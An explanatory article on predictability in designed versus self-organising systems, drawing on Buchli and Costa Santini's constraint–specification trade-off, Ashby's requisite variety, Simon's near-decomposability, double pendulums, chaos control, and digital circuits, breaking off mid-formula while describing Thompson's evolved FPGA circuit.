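# Predictability in designed and self-organising systems, and the trade-off between constraint and emergence

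## What constraint, self-organisation and predictability mean

A system is a set of parts that affect one another. Some systems reliably do what their builders planned, while others produce unplanned order and sometimes unwanted failures. Much of the difference depends on how freely the parts can act on each other. Engineers usually make a machine predictable by taking away some of that freedom, which raises the question of what they lose and how much of that loss they could avoid. This is an old question for machines and electrical networks, and it now also applies to AI agents, which are language models (neural networks trained to predict text) that take actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner.

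*Engineering complex systems*, Ottino's 2004 essay in *Nature*, distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. Its example of a complicated system is the most elaborate mechanical watches, which have about a thousand parts. A watchmaker can understand each part in isolation and rebuild the whole from the parts, but one key defect may stop the watch, and the watch does not adapt. The essay keeps the word "complex" for systems such as the web or the US power grid, where engineers developed the components but nobody planned how they would all connect. Road traffic is similar. *Complexity Engineering* (Buchli and Costa Santini, 2005) gives the example of a traffic jam filmed from a helicopter, where speeding up the film shows waves travelling through the cars. The waves form without any driver intending them, as each one brakes and accelerates in response to the car ahead.

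### Basic terms

A constraint is a built-in or imposed limit on the states a part can take or on how it can affect other parts. The pivot of a watch wheel is one. Degrees of freedom are the independent quantities needed to state a system's configuration. A loose wheel lying flat on a table has three, two for its position and one for its angle. Putting the wheel on its pivot leaves only the angle. Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part affects another. Topology is the pattern of which parts or agents can send information to which others.

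Self-organisation occurs when interactions among a system's parts produce order across the whole system, without a central controller or a blueprint of the result. Emergence occurs when interactions among parts produce behaviour in the whole that is not evident from the parts individually. The traffic wave is an example of both.

A specification is a statement, made in advance, of what a system must and must not do. Predictability is how accurately and how far ahead someone can forecast the system's behaviour. Controllability is the ability to bring a system to a chosen behaviour and keep it there, though control theorists also give the word a narrower mathematical meaning. Feedback control is steering a system by repeatedly measuring the result and correcting the error.

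### Designed, predictable, controllable, repeatable

A system can be designed without being constrained, because a designer can specify every component and leave the interactions open. This happened with the power grid, and Buchli and Costa Santini list nationwide blackouts among the unwelcome results of self-organisation. The makers of a lottery drum design it so that nobody can predict the draw. Even a double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, can move chaotically, however carefully a machinist cuts the rods.

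A system can be tightly constrained without a designer. When salt crystallises out of brine, each ion settles where the electrical forces of its neighbours hold it. No ion contains a plan of the crystal, so this is self-organisation under the definition above, but a chemist can predict the lattice and the angles between the crystal's faces. Predicting where in the dish the first crystal will appear is much harder. Buchli and Costa Santini give a biological example, the tobacco mosaic virus, whose particle has 2,130 identical protein subunits of 158 amino acids each. Biologists can take the particle apart, and the pieces will reassemble accurately into working virus in a test tube, because the shape of the subunits constrains them to fit together in only a few ways.

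Being able to predict something is also different from being able to control it. Astronomers can predict eclipses very accurately but cannot change them. James Watt's fly-ball governor, whose design he completed in 1788, keeps a steam engine's speed steady without forecasting the load. When the engine runs too fast, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Gershenson (2014) concludes in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* that the less predictable a situation is, the more its controller should rely on feedback rather than on acting before a disturbance.

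A repeatable process is not necessarily predictable. The Game of Life is a computer program in which cells on a grid switch on or off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Two runs from the same starting pattern go through the same steps. For many starting patterns, though, nobody knows a quicker way to find the thousandth step than to compute the 999 before it. Gershenson, following Stephen Wolfram, calls this computational irreducibility. By contrast, the exact sequence of a thousand fair coin tosses will practically never recur, but one can predict with about 95 per cent confidence that the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531.

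A claim that something is predictable is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity and the time span. *On Engineering and Emergence* (Fromm, 2006) points out that forecasters predict tomorrow's weather well and the general character of a season tolerably, but do badly at the time spans in between. It considers this pattern typical of complex systems. In chaotic motion, for instance, a mathematician can often predict the region in which the motion will remain, even for times too far ahead to predict the position within that region.

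### The trade-off principle of 2005

Buchli and Costa Santini, a roboticist and an electronics researcher who wrote their paper for a Santa Fe Institute summer school, gave the exchange between control and self-organisation a name and a notation. Under their self-organisation–specification trade-off, an engineer who increases control over a system suppresses its capacity to organise itself, and an engineer who leaves that capacity alone finds it hard to specify what the system should do. Suppose that a description of the system, at a chosen level of abstraction, takes N variables. The engineer constrains N_c of them to make the system do its job. The remaining N_u follow the system's own dynamics, so that

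N_c + N_u = N.

As N_c approaches N, outside forcing determines all of the behaviour, and no variables are left in which order could form by itself. Buchli and Costa Santini therefore describe classical engineering as the limit N_c → N of a more general discipline.

One of their examples is a hydraulic piston. A litre of oil contains something like 10²⁴ moving molecules, but the cylinder and seal restrict the relevant movement to one dimension, and the pressure sets the position along it. The constraints are orders of magnitude stronger than any pattern the oil might form by itself, so the designer can ignore such patterns. A digital logic gate depends on the same difference in strength.

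Buchli and Costa Santini list three benefits of leaving variables free. A self-organised process is robust, because it usually rests on a great many small parts and so has redundancy; it is adaptive, because the parts rearrange themselves when conditions change; and it produces results that nobody foresaw, some of them useful. They recommend controlling a few variables and leaving nearly all the others free, but they warn that the engineer must also build the right interactions into the system, so that the free variables settle into a state that meets the specification. Ganesh (2020), in *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design*, recommends a similar trade-off to designers of brain-inspired chips, whose newer components vary too much from one to the next for the usual methods of exact specification.

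Buchli and Costa Santini expect that an engineer could still predict and control certain aspects of a self-organising system's output, but that how the system produces that output would remain opaque and any guarantee would be statistical. They add that all engineering guarantees are statistical. This is a fair point, but a failure rate measured on thousands of identical bolts is much better evidence than an estimate for behaviour that may appear only once, in a state nobody has tested.

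### What the count of variables leaves open

The principle is close to true by definition at its end point, where an engineer dictates every variable, because self-organisation means order that comes from the parts' own interactions. What happens at intermediate levels of constraint is an empirical question. Self-organisation might decline steadily as N_c rises, persist and then collapse, or even increase at first. Fromm quotes the modeller Bruce Edmonds as saying that engineering a system enables some kinds of self-organisation as well as constraining them. The motorway example supports this, since traffic waves need lanes that keep the cars in file. Buchli and Costa Santini call their own ideas "rather conceptual". They left the obvious test to later work, which would be to vary the number of constrained variables in a simple model and observe the effect.

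Another difficulty is that N depends on who is describing the system. For a mechanic, the piston has one variable, its position, which the pressure fixes, so N = 1 and N_c = 1. For a physicist who tracks molecules, N is astronomically large, and it is unclear what N_c should be, because the pressure fixes averages over the molecules but not their individual paths. Buchli and Costa Santini notice this in the transistor, where one voltage strongly constrains the statistics of an enormous number of charge carriers. The notation does not specify whether to count this as one constrained variable or as billions.

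Predictability also depends on how an observer describes the system. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the general study of control and communication), showed this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a machine of five states. State a always leads to e, c leads to a, d leads to b, and b and e stay as they are. If an observer cannot tell a from d, or b from e, that observer sees three states and can always predict the next one, because {a, d} always leads to {b, e}, c always leads to {a, d}, and {b, e} persists. A second observer, who groups a, b and c together and d with e, finds the same machine unpredictable, because the first group sometimes changes and sometimes stays, with no visible reason. Ashby concluded that a very large system has no unique behaviour apart from a given observer. A coarse description can therefore be enough for prediction if it groups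 the right states.

Some constraints also cannot be located by counting variables. *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems* (Lawhead, 2015) takes an example from the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam. Three switches can each be on or off, and a rule allows only those states in which an odd number are on. The rule cuts the possible states from eight to four. Yet each switch is on in half of the allowed states, and each pair of switches shows all four combinations equally often, so checking the switches singly or in pairs would not reveal the rule. The degrees of freedom have dropped from three to two, because any two switches determine the third, but no particular switch is the constrained one. Such rules are fairly common in practice. For example, when a group of machines has a limit on the total power it may draw, each machine can seem unconstrained when examined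 alone.

The choice of variables to constrain matters at least as much as their number, so judging a constraint requires knowing how those variables are coupled to the rest of the system. Suppose a hundred cars are travelling in single file on a road where no one can overtake. Fixing the speed of the leading car constrains one variable but limits how fast every car behind can go, whereas fixing the radio station in all hundred cars constrains a hundred variables without affecting the traffic.

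### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that many systems consist of subsystems that are strongly coupled internally but only weakly coupled to each other. He called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one room has cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next door has cubicles at 14 and 16. A temperature gap halves every hour within a room and every hundred hours between the rooms. After six hours the 20-degree gap in the first room has shrunk to about 0.3 degrees, but the rooms, at roughly 20 and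 15 degrees, are still nearly 5 apart. A forecaster who needed four thermometers at the start now needs two, and after some weeks will need only one. Because the rooms are weakly coupled, the forecaster can predict each room separately for a while, and then predict the building from averages.

Solving a problem in parts can take far fewer trials than solving it all at once. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who must get all ten right at once faces 10²⁰ combinations and will try about half of them, or fifty billion billion, on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 trials on average.

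Separation into modules also limits the damage from a disturbance. Simon tells of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the piece in hand falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in one run, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then groups of ten of those, and so loses only a little work at each call. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption at every part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. This estimate undercounts Hora's work. The expected number of steps needed to add n parts without a break is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p, which gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 subassemblies. The ratio is therefore nearer to two thousand, so modular assembly is still far faster. Simon used the story to explain why nature is full of hierarchies.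 Forms with stable intermediate stages have time to evolve, even with no engineer to impose the divisions.

However, a system may be nearly decomposable only under calm conditions. Ashby pointed out that many couplings have a threshold, below which a disturbance has no effect. While disturbances stay small, such a system behaves like a collection of separate parts. A larger shock can cross many thresholds at once and connect the parts, and an engineer who had measured the couplings under calm conditions would not have predicted this.

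### Requisite variety

Simon's analysis concerns where influence travels. How large a repertoire a controller needs is the subject of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which the Cybernetics Society quotes in his own short form: "only variety can destroy variety". Variety here is the number of distinguishable states, or the logarithm of that number. If a regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different results follow, and regulation is imperfect. To cancel every disturbance, the regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* has the inequality

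V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E) is the variety that remains in the quantities one cares about, V(D) the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses, and K the part that passive buffering absorbs.

Suppose a greenhouse faces eight kinds of weather and has four settings for its heater and vents. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the weather gives a V(D) of 3 and the settings give a V(R) of 2. Without buffering, V(E) is at least 1 bit, so the temperature will end up at two or more different values however the gardener chooses the settings. Thicker walls that absorb one bit lower that minimum to zero. The gardener could also add more settings or accept a wider range of temperatures. Engineers very often lower V(D) instead, by constraining the parts so that fewer different things can go wrong, and this is a large part of why constraint is useful.

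The law sets a minimum, and a regulator with plenty of responses can still pick the wrong one. Gershenson also reports a generalisation, based on work by Bar-Yam, in which an efficient controller must be at least as complex as the thing it controls. Only variety that affects the controlled quantity counts towards this complexity. A thermostat with two settings can regulate a room that holds some 10²⁷ molecules of air, because almost all differences in how the molecules are arranged have no effect on the temperature.

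*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies Ashby's law to AI. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives four conditions for it: requisite variety, goal-setting, a working control loop and sufficient alignment of goals. This definition is wider than the engineering sense of controllability given above, because it concerns whether people get what they want from the world, which they might do without directly controlling any particular machine.

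### Disagreement over words

Readers who go from one author to the next will find the central terms changing meaning. Fromm treats self-organisation and emergence as interchangeable. Gershenson makes them opposites. He measures emergence by Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain an outcome is, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, this is

E = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

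Self-organisation is S = 1 − E, and complexity is C = E × S, which is greatest when E and S are both 0.5.

| Probability of heads | Emergence E | Self-organisation S | Complexity C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In Gershenson's scheme, a fair coin is all emergence, a coin that never lands heads is all self-organisation, and a coin with p = 0.11 has the highest complexity possible. Anyone with data can compute these numbers. But a coin has no interacting parts, and the formula cannot show where regularity came from. A stopped clock and a machine that an engineer has clamped rigid both have S = 1. S is better read as a measure of order, whether self-made or imposed. It is not a direct test of Buchli and Costa Santini's principle, because that principle depends on where the order comes from.

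Lawhead instead treats emergence itself as a constraint, a restriction on the states that a whole system can enter, like the rule about the three switches. In his terms, it would make little sense to say that constraint suppresses emergence. In Gershenson's terms, the statement is nearly true by definition, at least for constraints that make outcomes more regular. Under the definitions given at the start, it is an empirical claim that may be true of some systems and false of others.

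In their October preprint *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, Li, Ren and Lu (2026) try to replace such words with measurable quantities. They propose scoring systems on controllability, reproducibility and how far the systems can be formalised. Their opening cases, including a drone swarm that fails under overly strict rules, are illustrative narratives, and they say their small pilot experiment neither supports nor falsifies any of their hypotheses.

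## A four-bar linkage and a double pendulum

Mechanical engineers had an exact way to count degrees of freedom long before anyone wrote about a trade-off between control and self-organisation. Franz Reuleaux set out a general theory of machines in a book that Alexander Kennedy translated in 1876 as *The Kinematics of Machinery*. He defined a machine as a set of resistant bodies arranged so that the forces of nature do work "accompanied by certain determinate motions", as quoted in course notes from Ohio University. A course at the University of Almería still teaches nearly the same wording. A motion is determinate when the shape of the parts determines the path, whatever the direction of the force. For example, a hinged door swings along the same arc whichever side it is pushed from.

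Two simple devices show what this determinacy depends on. Both consist of rigid bars, which engineers call links, joined by pins so that they turn in one plane. A double pendulum is two bars hanging end to end from a fixed support. A four-bar linkage, found in many windscreen wipers, is a closed loop of four bars, one of which, the frame, stays still.

### Counting what the joints leave free

Like the loose wheel on a table, a loose bar in a plane has three degrees of freedom, and each pin joint removes two. The number of degrees of freedom of the whole mechanism, its mobility, is therefore

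M = 3(n − 1) − 2j,

where n is the number of links including the frame and j is the number of pin joints. Engineers know this as Grübler's equation, which Canfield (2017), in *ME3610 Part I Overview of the history of Machines and Mechanisms*, dates to 1883.

The double pendulum has three links (the frame and two bars) and two joints, so M = 6 − 4 = 2. Connecting its free end to the frame with another bar adds three degrees of freedom, but the bar's two joints remove four. The result is a four-bar linkage with n = 4, j = 4 and M = 1. Adding one more bar in the same way would normally reduce M to zero and make the mechanism rigid.

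With M = 1, one angle determines the position of every bar, apart from a choice that the mechanic makes during assembly. Suppose the frame is 4 cm long, the driven bar (the crank) 2 cm, the connecting bar 4 cm and the last bar 3 cm. The crank's angle fixes the position of its free end. The joint between the other two moving bars must then be 4 cm from that end and 3 cm from the far pivot on the frame, so it lies where two circles cross, which can happen in at most two points. When the crank is at 90 degrees to the frame, the last bar can only be at about 92 or 214 degrees, measured the same way.

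These two positions belong to two ways of assembling the same four bars. As the crank turns, the distance between the centres of the circles varies from 2 to 6 cm. The two crossing points merge only when the centres are 1 cm or 7 cm apart, so this linkage cannot move from one assembly to the other.

### Why one degree of freedom is too few for chaos

The geometry fixes the shape of the linkage at each crank angle, but the timing depends on the forces. If the linkage is frictionless and moves under gravity alone, its state is two numbers, the crank's angle and its speed. Because the total energy stays constant, each angle permits only one speed, either forwards or backwards. In general, the linkage therefore repeats the same cycle, either swinging to and fro or turning in full circles. A small error in measuring the starting state gives the forecast a slightly wrong period, so it drifts away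 from the real motion in proportion to time. Friction brings the linkage to rest.

The same conclusion follows from a more general argument. The paths of a deterministic system through its possible states cannot cross, because the state at a crossing would have two different futures. If two numbers describe the state, the paths lie on a surface, where they cannot tangle without crossing. A double pendulum's state has four numbers, two angles and two speeds. Because its energy is constant, only three of these can vary independently, but three are enough for the paths to wind past one another without meeting.

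The argument fails when an outside force varies with time, because the point in the force's cycle becomes another variable. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sensitivity to Initial Conditions* demonstrates this by simulating a single pendulum with friction and a periodic push. The simulation compares two copies whose starting angles and speeds differ by a millionth. The copies converge when the quality factor, which rises as friction falls, is 1.372. They converge more slowly at 1.375 and 1.3757, and separate exponentially at 1.376. A change of 0.3 per cent in one parameter is enough to make the motion chaotic without adding joints. A four-bar linkage under a varying load could in principle lose its regular timing in a similar way, but the crank angle would still determine the position of every bar, and a motor that held the crank at a set speed would restore the timing.

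### The prediction horizon

In chaotic motion, a small initial error δ₀ grows on average as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀·e^(λt).

The rate λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions* (2026) gives the formal definition and applies it to the double pendulum:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/t)·ln(δ(t)/δ₀).

The inner limit shrinks the initial error towards zero so that it does not disturb the motion, and the outer limit averages the error's growth rate over an increasingly long time. If λ is positive and the motion stays bounded, the motion is chaotic.

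A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ has a useful forecast until δ₀·e^(λT) reaches Δ. Solving for T gives the prediction horizon,

T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀).

For example, with λ = 5 per second and a tolerance of 1 radian (about 57 degrees), an initial error of 0.001 radians gives a horizon of about 1.4 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it only to about 4.1 seconds, because each tenfold improvement adds about 0.46 seconds. A forecast for a full minute would need an initial error of about 10⁻¹³⁰ radians, which no instrument could approach.

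Changing the machine can improve prediction more than measuring it better. If every bar is four times as long and the proportions and starting angles stay the same, an ideal double pendulum moves half as fast, so λ halves. In the example, the horizon doubles to about 2.8 seconds, which would otherwise take a thousandfold improvement in measurement. Adding the fourth bar removes this kind of error growth altogether, at least without a varying force, but it also prevents most of the movements a double pendulum can make.

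The formula is only a rough guide. *Predictability* describes it as too naive for realistic systems, partly because λ is a long-run average and errors grow faster at some moments than at others. The exponent also describes infinitesimal errors, whereas a forecaster starts with a finite error and wants to know when it will become large. Once two predicted positions are on opposite sides of the pivot, they cannot get much further apart, so exponential growth has to stop.

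A double pendulum is not always chaotic. Cabrera, Leonel and Marti (2023), in *Regular and chaotic phase space fraction in the double pendulum*, calculated how much of its motion is chaotic at each energy. Regular motion predominates at low and very high energies, while chaotic motion becomes abundant at intermediate energies. At the same energy, one starting position can lead to regular motion and another to chaos. The pattern is physically plausible, because small swings are nearly those of two ordinary pendulums, and gravity hardly affects a pendulum that whirls fast enough. Two degrees of freedom therefore allow chaos but do not guarantee it, so mobility alone is not enough to determine a prediction horizon.

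Engineers encounter growing errors when they fit models to real double pendulums. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2025) describe a 2024 contest in which teams controlled a double pendulum with links of 20 and 30 cm. One team adjusted the masses and other parameters of a simulator until its motion matched recordings from the machine. The team used only the first 1.5 seconds of each recording, because longer recordings made the fit harder to find, and gave later moments less weight because errors had accumulated by then. The team chose the cut-off for practical reasons and it does not measure λ, but it shows how short a stretch of motion they found useful for comparing the simulator with the machine.

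### Where the count fails

The mobility formula assumes perfectly rigid links and ideal joints, and the notes from Ohio University describe both as simplifications. In a worn joint, where the hole has become too wide for the pin, the joint removes no degrees of freedom until the pin touches the side. If one of the linkage's four joints is loose in this way, the count is 9 − 6 = 3 instead of 1. The extra freedom extends only across the gap, perhaps a tenth of a millimetre, so the bars rattle but still follow roughly the intended path.

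The formula also ignores lengths, so it can be wrong when the lengths are special. On many steam locomotives, a single rod joins the cranks of three wheels on the same side. The frame, the three wheels and the rod give n = 5, and the three axle bearings and three crank pins give j = 6, so M = 0, which implies that the wheels cannot turn. They do turn, because the cranks are equal and parallel, which makes one of the constraints redundant. If one crank were slightly too long, the mechanism would jam unless the bearings had some play.

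A different problem arises when the opposite bars of a four-bar linkage are equal in length, so that they form a parallelogram. The same bars can also be assembled in a crossed shape, and the two shapes coincide when all four bars lie in one line. From that position the linkage can move into either shape, and the crank angle does not determine which. Locomotive builders avoid this by setting the cranks on opposite sides of the engine a quarter-turn apart, so that the two sides never reach the ambiguous position together.

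### Holding a double pendulum upright

A double pendulum's motion can't be predicted for long, but a controller can hold it upright for most of a minute by continually correcting it. Both bars balance when they point straight up, but the slightest disturbance makes them fall. Robotics researchers use this as a test in which only one motor drives the pendulum. In the Pendubot, the motor drives the upper joint, or shoulder, and in the Acrobot it drives the joint between the bars, or elbow. The controller must swing the bars up from rest and then keep them upright.

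Zhang, Sathuluri and Zimmermann (2023) used two controllers in *Solving the swing-up and balance task for the Acrobot and Pendubot*. A program trained by trial and reward swings the pendulum up until it is close enough to the top for a linear controller to take over. The linear controller multiplies each measured deviation in angle and speed by a fixed number and adds the results to get the motor's torque. It works only near the upright position, where the motion is approximately linear and the motor is strong enough to reverse the fall.

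Karydakis and Chatzilygeroudis (2026), in *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, used one controller for the whole movement. It measures the angles and speeds, calculates a series of movements over a short period ahead, and applies only the torque for the first of them. It repeats this about 400 times a second on the Pendubot and 240 on the Acrobot. In ten one-minute trials without disturbances, each machine reached the upright position every time. The Pendubot stayed within the upright region for a median of 55.5 seconds, and the Acrobot for 51.5 seconds. When the researchers disturbed the motion with brief random torques, the Pendubot still succeeded in all ten trials and the Acrobot in seven. The researchers allowed a very small torque at the Acrobot's supposedly passive joint to offset friction, and they have not yet achieved reliable performance without it.

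The controller did not need to forecast the whole minute because each measurement replaced the old error with a new one, which had only a few thousandths of a second to grow. At the rate in the worked example, 5 per second, an error grows by about 1.3 per cent between corrections made 400 times a second, but would grow nearly 150-fold between corrections made once a second. Feedback can make up for poor predictability in this way, but it needs power, sensors and a computer for as long as the pendulum is to stay up, whereas the four-bar linkage keeps its constraint without power.

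The 2024 contest that Wiebe and colleagues describe gives an idea of how good the model has to be. Four teams tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through reward. The table's simulated robustness score is the share of swing-ups that succeeded under noise, delay, wrong parameters and other disturbances. The hardware columns show the number of successes in ten trials of ten seconds each, with unannounced disturbances.

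| Controller | Simulated robustness, Acrobot | Real Acrobot | Real Pendubot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 | 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 | 10 |
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 | 7 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 | 2 |

MC-PILCO had by far the lowest score in simulation but succeeded in every trial on the real machines. For the hardware phase, its team trained it on data recorded from the real Acrobot, and Wiebe and colleagues conclude that this let it capture effects missing from the simple mathematical model. HistorySAC, the best of the four in the Acrobot simulations, brought the real Acrobot up only once. Ten trials are too few to separate MC-PILCO from AR-EAPO, but the gap between MC-PILCO's ten successes and HistorySAC's one is harder to attribute to luck. The EvolSAC team could not attend to tune its controller on site.

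### Steering chaos with small corrections

Upright balance is a state the designer chose in advance. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that a controller can also use patterns already present in chaotic motion. Such motion typically passes close to infinitely many periodic orbits, cycles that would repeat exactly if nothing disturbed them. All are unstable, so the system soon leaves any cycle it approaches. The method is to select a useful cycle and keep the system on it by slightly adjusting a single quantity, such as a voltage.

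The controller observes the system once per cycle. Let u be its distance from the chosen orbit in the direction in which errors grow, and let Λ be the factor by which that distance grows in one cycle. Changing the adjustable quantity by p moves the orbit itself by about g·p in that direction. The distance after the next cycle is then

u′ = g·p + Λ(u − g·p),

which is zero if the controller chooses p = Λu/((Λ − 1)g).

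Suppose that Λ = 2, g = 1 and u = 0.01. The controller sets p to 0.02, which moves the orbit to 0.02 and leaves the system 0.01 short of it. In the next cycle, the instability doubles that gap to 0.02, which takes the system back to zero, where the original orbit was. In the full method, errors also shrink along another direction, so once the growing error is gone, the system approaches the orbit by itself.

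Ott and colleagues don't need the system's equations. They obtain the orbit, the growth factor and the effect of p from recorded measurements, and they need these only near the orbit. Because the corrections must stay small, the controller has to wait until the chaotic motion comes close enough to the orbit. The average wait grows as a power, greater than one, of the inverse of the largest permitted correction, so halving an already very small limit more than doubles the wait. Noise below a certain size does no harm, but an occasional large disturbance can throw the system off the orbit and force another wait. Ott and colleagues tested these predictions on the Hénon map, a simple pair of equations that produces chaos.

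Ditto, Rauseo and Spano soon applied the method to a physical system, in a 1990 experiment cited by Physics Today's *Controlling chaos*. They held the system near orbits that repeated after one or two cycles and switched between them at will. Ott and colleagues saw this kind of switching as the main benefit of leaving a system chaotic. Small corrections can only slightly alter the cycle of a system that already repeats one stable cycle, but in a chaotic system they can select among very different cycles. Ott and colleagues also suggested that engineers might build chaos into a machine meant for several uses. Such a machine would have many possible behaviours, and its controller would restrict it to one at a time.

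Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used a chaotic system's sensitivity to small disturbances to direct it quickly towards a chosen state. Their procedure applies to systems that a one-variable map approximately describes, and it still worked when noise was present.

Some systems complete a cycle before a controller can measure, calculate and act. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) dealt with this by calculating each correction one or more cycles before it was due, and demonstrated the method numerically on the Hénon map. The model must then predict further ahead. With Λ = 2, a measurement error doubles each cycle, so a controller that works three cycles ahead acts on an error eight times as large.

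## A clocked digital circuit and a circuit produced by artificial evolution

Forecasts of a double pendulum fail because its motion enlarges small errors. Digital engineers get long, repeatable computations out of imperfect parts by making small errors shrink at every step. Their basic component is the logic gate, a few transistors whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule. An inverter, for example, gives a high voltage when its input is low and a low voltage when its input is high. The current through a single transistor varies continuously with the voltages on it, its temperature and slight differences in manufacture, but digital designers use almost none of this variation.

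### Two voltages and a gap

Take a family of gates that run on 5 volts, with the other values chosen for illustration. Each gate accepts any input up to 1.5 V as a 0 and any input from 3.5 V upwards as a 1. Between them lies a forbidden gap, where the designer has no guarantee of what the gate will do. As long as its inputs are valid, a gate's output is at most 0.5 V for a 0 and at least 4.5 V for a 1. The rule for outputs is therefore stricter than the rule for inputs, and the difference is the noise margin:

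- for a 0, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 V
- for a 1, 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.0 V

Suppose each wire picks up as much as 0.6 V of interference from its neighbours. A 0 that leaves one gate at 0.5 V reaches the next at 1.1 V at most, which still counts as a 0. The second gate then produces an output that is again within 0.5 V of the ideal value, as does every later gate. If the gates were amplifiers that passed on exactly the voltage they received, the signal could reach 1.7 V after two wires, which is in the gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1.

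A gate restores the signal because, inside the valid ranges, its output hardly responds to small changes in its input. Let eₙ be the error after gate n, η the largest disturbance on a wire, and g the fraction of an input error that gets through to the output. Then

eₙ₊₁ ≤ g(eₙ + η).

If g = 1, the errors can add up without limit. If g is less than 1 and the first signal is clean, the error never exceeds gη/(1 − g), however long the chain. With g = 0.1 and η = 0.6 V, that limit is less than 0.07 V. But g cannot be small everywhere, because the output has to swing across its full range while the input crosses the gap. Inside the gap, the gate therefore magnifies errors.

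A disturbance large enough to carry a signal across the gap produces a clean but wrong value, which later gates pass on without correcting. These errors become rare very quickly as the margin grows relative to the interference. If the interference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 V, it exceeds a 1 V margin about once in 10²³ readings. With a standard deviation of 0.2 V, it exceeds that margin about once in 3.5 million.

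The designer gives up capacity for this reliability. A wire on which instruments could distinguish fifty voltages carries only two, or one bit instead of about 5.6. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of research on evolved circuits, Gordon and Bentley note that digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation. Human designers can still build much more complex computations digitally, because they have far fewer interactions to think about.

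### Waiting for signals to settle

A circuit must also read the restored voltages at the right time. Each gate takes a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to respond, so signals that travel by different routes arrive at different times. Suppose a signal A reaches an AND gate both directly and through an inverter. An AND gate gives a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and A and its opposite are never both 1, so the output should always be 0. But when A changes from 0 to 1, the inverter takes perhaps 5 nanoseconds to respond. During that time both inputs are 1, and the AND gate can produce a brief false pulse.

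In a synchronous circuit, storage elements called flip-flops copy their inputs only when a clock signal ticks. False pulses between ticks do no harm because no flip-flop stores them. The designer has to leave enough time between ticks for signals to get through the slowest route. If that route has 20 gates and each takes 5 nanoseconds, the signals need 100 nanoseconds to settle, so the clock can tick at most ten million times a second. A result that is ready after 10 nanoseconds is not stored until 90 nanoseconds later. In return, Gordon and Bentley explain, the manufacturer can guarantee that the chip will match its digital description within a stated range of conditions, so the same design works on many chips.

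Buchli and Costa Santini use the logic gate to illustrate their trade-off between self-organisation and specification. A gate's materials and geometry create strong built-in electric fields, and the input voltages add others. As with the hydraulic piston, these constraints far outweigh any self-organisation among the charge carriers, the mobile charges that make up the current. They add that a gate held near its switching point would show oscillations and larger fluctuations, which they regard as signs of self-organisation. Every gate passes through that region whenever its output changes, so strong fields alone do not make the circuit predictable. The circuit also needs a clock, so that no flip-flop reads a gate while it is switching.

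### A search without the digital rules

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tried leaving these constraints out. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that an engineer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip and encoded each candidate circuit as a string of 1,800 bits. No setting could damage the chip, so a search could try any of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible strings.

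The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by giving a steady 5 V for one and 0 V for the other. A designer with a 6-megahertz clock could do this easily by counting the ticks during the high half of each wave, about 300 at 10 kilohertz and 3,000 at 1 kilohertz, and checking whether the count passes 512. Thompson supplied no clock and no external component that could serve as a timer. His cells responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of even the faster tone lasted more than 20,000 times as long. He writes that many people thought the task impossible.

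He used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly copies its better candidates with random changes. It started from 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score was proportional to

|k₁·I₁ − k₂·I₁₀|,

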